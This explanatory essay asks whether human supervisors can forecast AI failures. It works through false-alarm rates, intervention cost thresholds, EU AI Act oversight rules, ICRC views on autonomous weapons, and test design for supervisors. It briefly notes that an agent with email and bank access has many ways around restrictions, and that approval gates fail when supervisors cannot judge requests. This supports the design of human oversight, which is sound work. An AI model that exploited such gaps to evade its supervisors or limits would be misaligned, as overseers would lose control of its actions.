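| Alarms for each failure caught | 71 | 46 |
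| Share of alarms that are right | 1.4% | 2.2% |

The supervisor would be worse at forecasting the AI's failures than the human's, but even the forecasts about the human would be nearly useless as warnings. The forecasts are poor warnings mostly because failures are rare, and less because the AI is harder to predict than the human.

A real supervisor would soon notice that nearly every alarm was false, and would wait for stronger signs of trouble. If they flagged only 5% of successful landings, then under the usual assumptions behind d′ they would raise about 47 alarms for each AI failure they caught and 22 for each human failure. But they would catch only 11% of the AI's failures and 24% of the human's.

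### When is it worth intervening?

Whether a supervisor should act on such weak alarms depends on what the errors cost. Let C be the cost of an intervention, such as a remote pilot taking over the landing, and X the cost of a crash that the intervention would have prevented. If p is the chance that the landing will fail, intervening is worthwhile when

pX > C, or X / C > 1 / p

The supervisor catches one failure for every 71 alarms about the AI (1/p = 71), so intervening after an alarm is worthwhile only if a crash is more than 71 times as bad as an intervention. About one in 134 of the AI's landings without an alarm would also fail, so if a crash is more than 134 times as bad as an intervention, the supervisor should take over every landing.

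| Best decision at a 1% failure rate | AI: crash cost ÷ intervention cost | Human operator: crash cost ÷ intervention cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | Below 71 | Below 46 |
| Intervene when forecasting failure | 71 to 134 | 46 to 204 |
| Always intervene | Above 134 | Above 204 |

The supervisor's forecasts are useful only in the middle row. If an intervention costs $1,000 and a crash costs $50,000, the supervisor should act on alarms about the human but ignore those about the AI. If a crash costs $150,000, the supervisor should still act on alarms about the human but always take over from the AI, so there is little point in having the AI fly.

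Supervisors may have different incentives from the public. If a company reprimands them for every delay but rarely discovers the problems they miss, they will intervene less often than the public would want.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice unexpected performance, override its output and stop it safely.

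These duties mostly concern detection and the power to act. The article doesn't explicitly require supervisors to foresee failures, and it sets no minimum for how many they must catch. Supervisors must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes as overtrust in AI outputs. But a supervisor can know about the bias in general and still not notice it in a particular case, so awareness may not be enough. The students in the spacecraft experiment didn't realize they were worse at forecasting the AI, and Kandul and colleagues point out that people who underestimate such a gap will not try to close it.

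The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although there are exceptions for some policing and border control. The second check helps less if both people tend to make the same mistakes. If each accepts 20% of false matches independently, 4% will get past both, but the figure could be close to 20% if they both fall for the same misleading resemblances.

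None of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that fall under other EU safety laws. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

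### Weapons that nobody can predict

The AI Act does not cover military systems. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains why predictability matters legally. An autonomous weapon selects its target after someone activates it, by comparing sensor readings with a general profile, such as the shape of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore doesn't know exactly what, when or where it will strike. To comply with the law, a commander must judge in advance whether every strike that is possible in the area while the weapon is active would be lawful.

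The commander must rule out every unlawful strike, but doesn't have to foresee which strike will happen. The ICRC considers ruling out unlawful strikes possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings. It is particularly concerned about weapons that continue to learn after activation, because tests done beforehand may no longer show how they will behave.

Even a very simple weapon can fail this standard. The ICRC counts land mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. A mine follows one fixed rule, but the person who lays it cannot foresee who will step on it.

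Governments have not agreed to binding rules on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because decisions required consensus and the United States and Russia were among the opponents. Instead, government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and countries will then decide whether to make it binding. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the outcome.

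### How predictable is predictable enough?

A ban on weapons that people can't "sufficiently" predict needs some way to decide what is sufficient. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) examined the problem in a 2020 report by Arthur Holland Michel, *The Black Box, Unlocked*. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which announced the report, says it is unclear how anyone could measure or enforce a suitable threshold. The proposals listed in *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI* include standard metrics for predictability.

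Kandul and colleagues suggest using human predictability as the benchmark. If supervisors predict a machine's behavior less accurately than that of a person doing the same job, the machine is harder to control and someone should look for a remedy. This benchmark is measurable, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that supervision will work. In the illustration above, 45 of every 46 alarms about the human operator, who sets the benchmark, would be false. The benchmark also depends on the person chosen, since an erratic operator would make almost any machine look acceptable.

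Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven take a different approach in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), a philosophical account that Kandul and colleagues cite, and propose two conditions for control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. The tracing condition requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

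Neither condition requires someone to watch the machine or be ready to stop it. An automatic brake could meet both if it reliably stopped for pedestrians and its designers understood when it would fail. A bored supervisor with a stop button might meet neither. Predictability still matters on this account, because a person can hardly understand a system's capabilities without some idea of how it will behave. But that person may be an engineer working long before the machine is in use.

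### Easy to foresee but worse at the job

A human operator can be easier to anticipate than a machine and still cause more accidents. Kandul and colleagues say their findings do not mean people should replace AI systems, and note that AI performs better than people in many real applications. Any gain in performance has to be weighed against the loss of predictability.

The table extends the earlier illustration to a case where the AI fails on 1% of landings and the human operator on 2%. The supervisor intervenes whenever a failure is forecast. Each intervention costs $1,000 and prevents any crash that would have followed. A crash costs $100,000.

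| Per 1,000 landings | Crashes | Interventions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| AI with a supervisor | 4.6 | 386 | $844,000 |
| Human operator alone | 20 | 0 | $2,000,000 |
| Human operator with a supervisor | 6.8 | 309 | $991,000 |

Supervision saves over $1 million with the human operator but only $156,000 with the AI. The supervised AI is still the cheapest option and crashes least. A rule allowing only the more predictable operator would cause about two extra crashes per 1,000 landings.

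Making a machine more predictable can be worthwhile even if it makes the machine slightly worse. Suppose a new version of the AI flew in a more familiar style, so the supervisor could catch 66% of its failures instead of 54%. The new version could then fail about a third more often than the old one without causing more crashes.

But these totals assume that every crash is equally bad and that crashes happen independently. Copies of one machine can all fail at once, as when more than 1,500 of Waymo's taxis stalled during the San Francisco power cut. A city can cope with 1,500 stalled cars much more easily over a year than in a day. A supervisor who can manage the average number of failures might be helpless when so many happen together, so a comparison of operators should also include the worst day.

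### Can limits and tests replace foresight?

A factory can put a robot arm in a cage that cuts the power when someone opens the door. Workers are then safe even if they can't predict the arm's movements. The ICRC (2019) observes that standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars require supervision or a fail-safe as well as predictability, and restrict where and how the machine operates.

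Armed forces already use limits of this kind. According to the ICRC's 2026 paper, they typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. Most of these limits reduce the number of things that can go wrong, so the supervisor has less to foresee.

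Testing is another alternative. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) propose that armed forces should deploy an AI system only when test evidence gives them "justified confidence" in it. They argue that the acceptable error rate depends on the job, so a 5% rate might be tolerable for a system that gives recommendations but not for one that controls a lethal weapon. They also want a fallback or "kill switch" in case the system misbehaves.

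Demonstrating a low failure rate takes many tests. If a system passes all of n independent tests, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. It must pass about 300 tests without a failure to show a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%.

That calculation holds only if the tests resemble the situations where people will use the system. Browne and Bailey warn that an AI system can succeed in a realistic demonstration and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Distribution shift can therefore mislead testers much as it misleads observers. A software update may also make the old test results irrelevant.

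Limits can fail too, if the machine finds an option that the designers didn't consider. An agent with access to email and a company's bank account has many ways around a restriction. Limits and tests still protect better than a supervisor who must catch a rare failure in two seconds. They also let engineers predict the machine's behavior before it runs, when they have time to check their predictions.

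### A profile for two contrasting tasks

The five task features can help a manager decide which kind of control to rely on. The table applies them to two invented but realistic tasks. In one, an AI program sorts a law firm's documents into relevant and irrelevant, and staff review the results. In the other, an AI agent works for several hours on a company's software, with permission to change files and run commands.

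| Feature | Evidence that it makes machines harder to forecast | Document sorting | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochasticity | Strong, from mathematics and repeated runs | Low, if the program usually gives a document the same label | High, because small early differences can lead to different fixes |
| Distribution shift | Moderate, from a theorem and experiments on machines | Occasional, when new kinds of document arrive | Frequent, because projects differ and the model may change |
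| Action granularity | Moderate, because the unit clearly changes scores but the effect of finer units varies | Coarse, with one label per document | Fine, with hundreds of commands |
| Horizon | Moderate for exact sequences, weak for outcomes | One step | Many steps, with later ones depending on earlier ones |
| Superhuman strategies | Moderate for board games, weak elsewhere | Unlikely | Possible, if the agent finds fixes that the supervisor wouldn't |

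These grades are a judgment about forecasts of machine behavior. No experiment seems to have shown that any of the five features makes machine behavior harder to forecast to a greater degree than human behavior. The profile therefore indicates where a machine is likely to be difficult to supervise, but not whether a person would be easier.

Document sorting scores low on most of the features, and the firm can undo nearly every mistake before it matters. Human control is therefore credible here even if nobody can predict how the program will label a given document. The weak point is the pile marked irrelevant, which staff may never open, but they can check it by reading a random sample. If 2% of the pile is relevant, a sample of 150 documents has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of the program's mistakes.

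A supervisor is unlikely to foresee every command the software agent will run and probably couldn't read them all in time. The company can reduce the need for foresight by having the agent work on a copy of the software and by keeping backups. The supervisor can then concentrate on the few actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to customers. If 5 of 500 actions can't be undone, the agent can stop and ask for approval before each of those 5.

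Approval is a safeguard only if the supervisor can tell a good request from a bad one. Someone who doesn't understand why the agent is trying to delete a database will either approve everything or block everything. Neither response uses human judgment, and it would be more honest for the company to remove the agent's permission to delete.

### A pilot test with the intended supervisors

Before an organization relies on its supervisors to foresee failures, it can test whether they are able to. The test should use the people who will do the job, since students or engineers may forecast better or worse than they would.

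The organization would first record several human operators and several runs of the machine on the same tasks. Using several operators avoids a weakness of the spacecraft experiment, which had one AI and probably one pilot. Each recording would stop at the last moment when an intervention could still help. The supervisors would estimate the probability that the attempt would fail and say whether they would intervene, given the real consequences. Half of them would see the human operators first, and the other half would see the machine first.

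Failures would have to be more common in the test than in normal work. Measuring a hit rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 failures, which would require 10,000 attempts at a 1% failure rate. The organization could instead select recordings so that a third show failures, then use the formula above to calculate how many false alarms to expect at the normal failure rate.

But supervisors who see many failures will come to expect them, so a second stage should take place during ordinary work or a realistic simulation, with a few planted failures among many successes. This stage would also show whether supervisors stay alert when almost nothing goes wrong.

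The organization should compare the accuracy of the supervisors' forecasts with that of two baselines, one that gives every attempt the average failure rate and one from a simple computer program trained on similar recordings. If the program forecasts failures well and the supervisors don't, the recordings contain warning signs that the supervisors are missing, and an automatic alarm or better training for supervisors might help. If neither can forecast failures, the warning signs may come too late or not exist.

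Finally, the organization can use its own figures to fill in a cost table like the one for the spacecraft, including the case where the machine has no supervisor. If supervision hardly reduces the machine's losses, the organization shouldn't count it as a safeguard, even if the supervisors feel confident. It would have to repeat at least part of the test after each major update.
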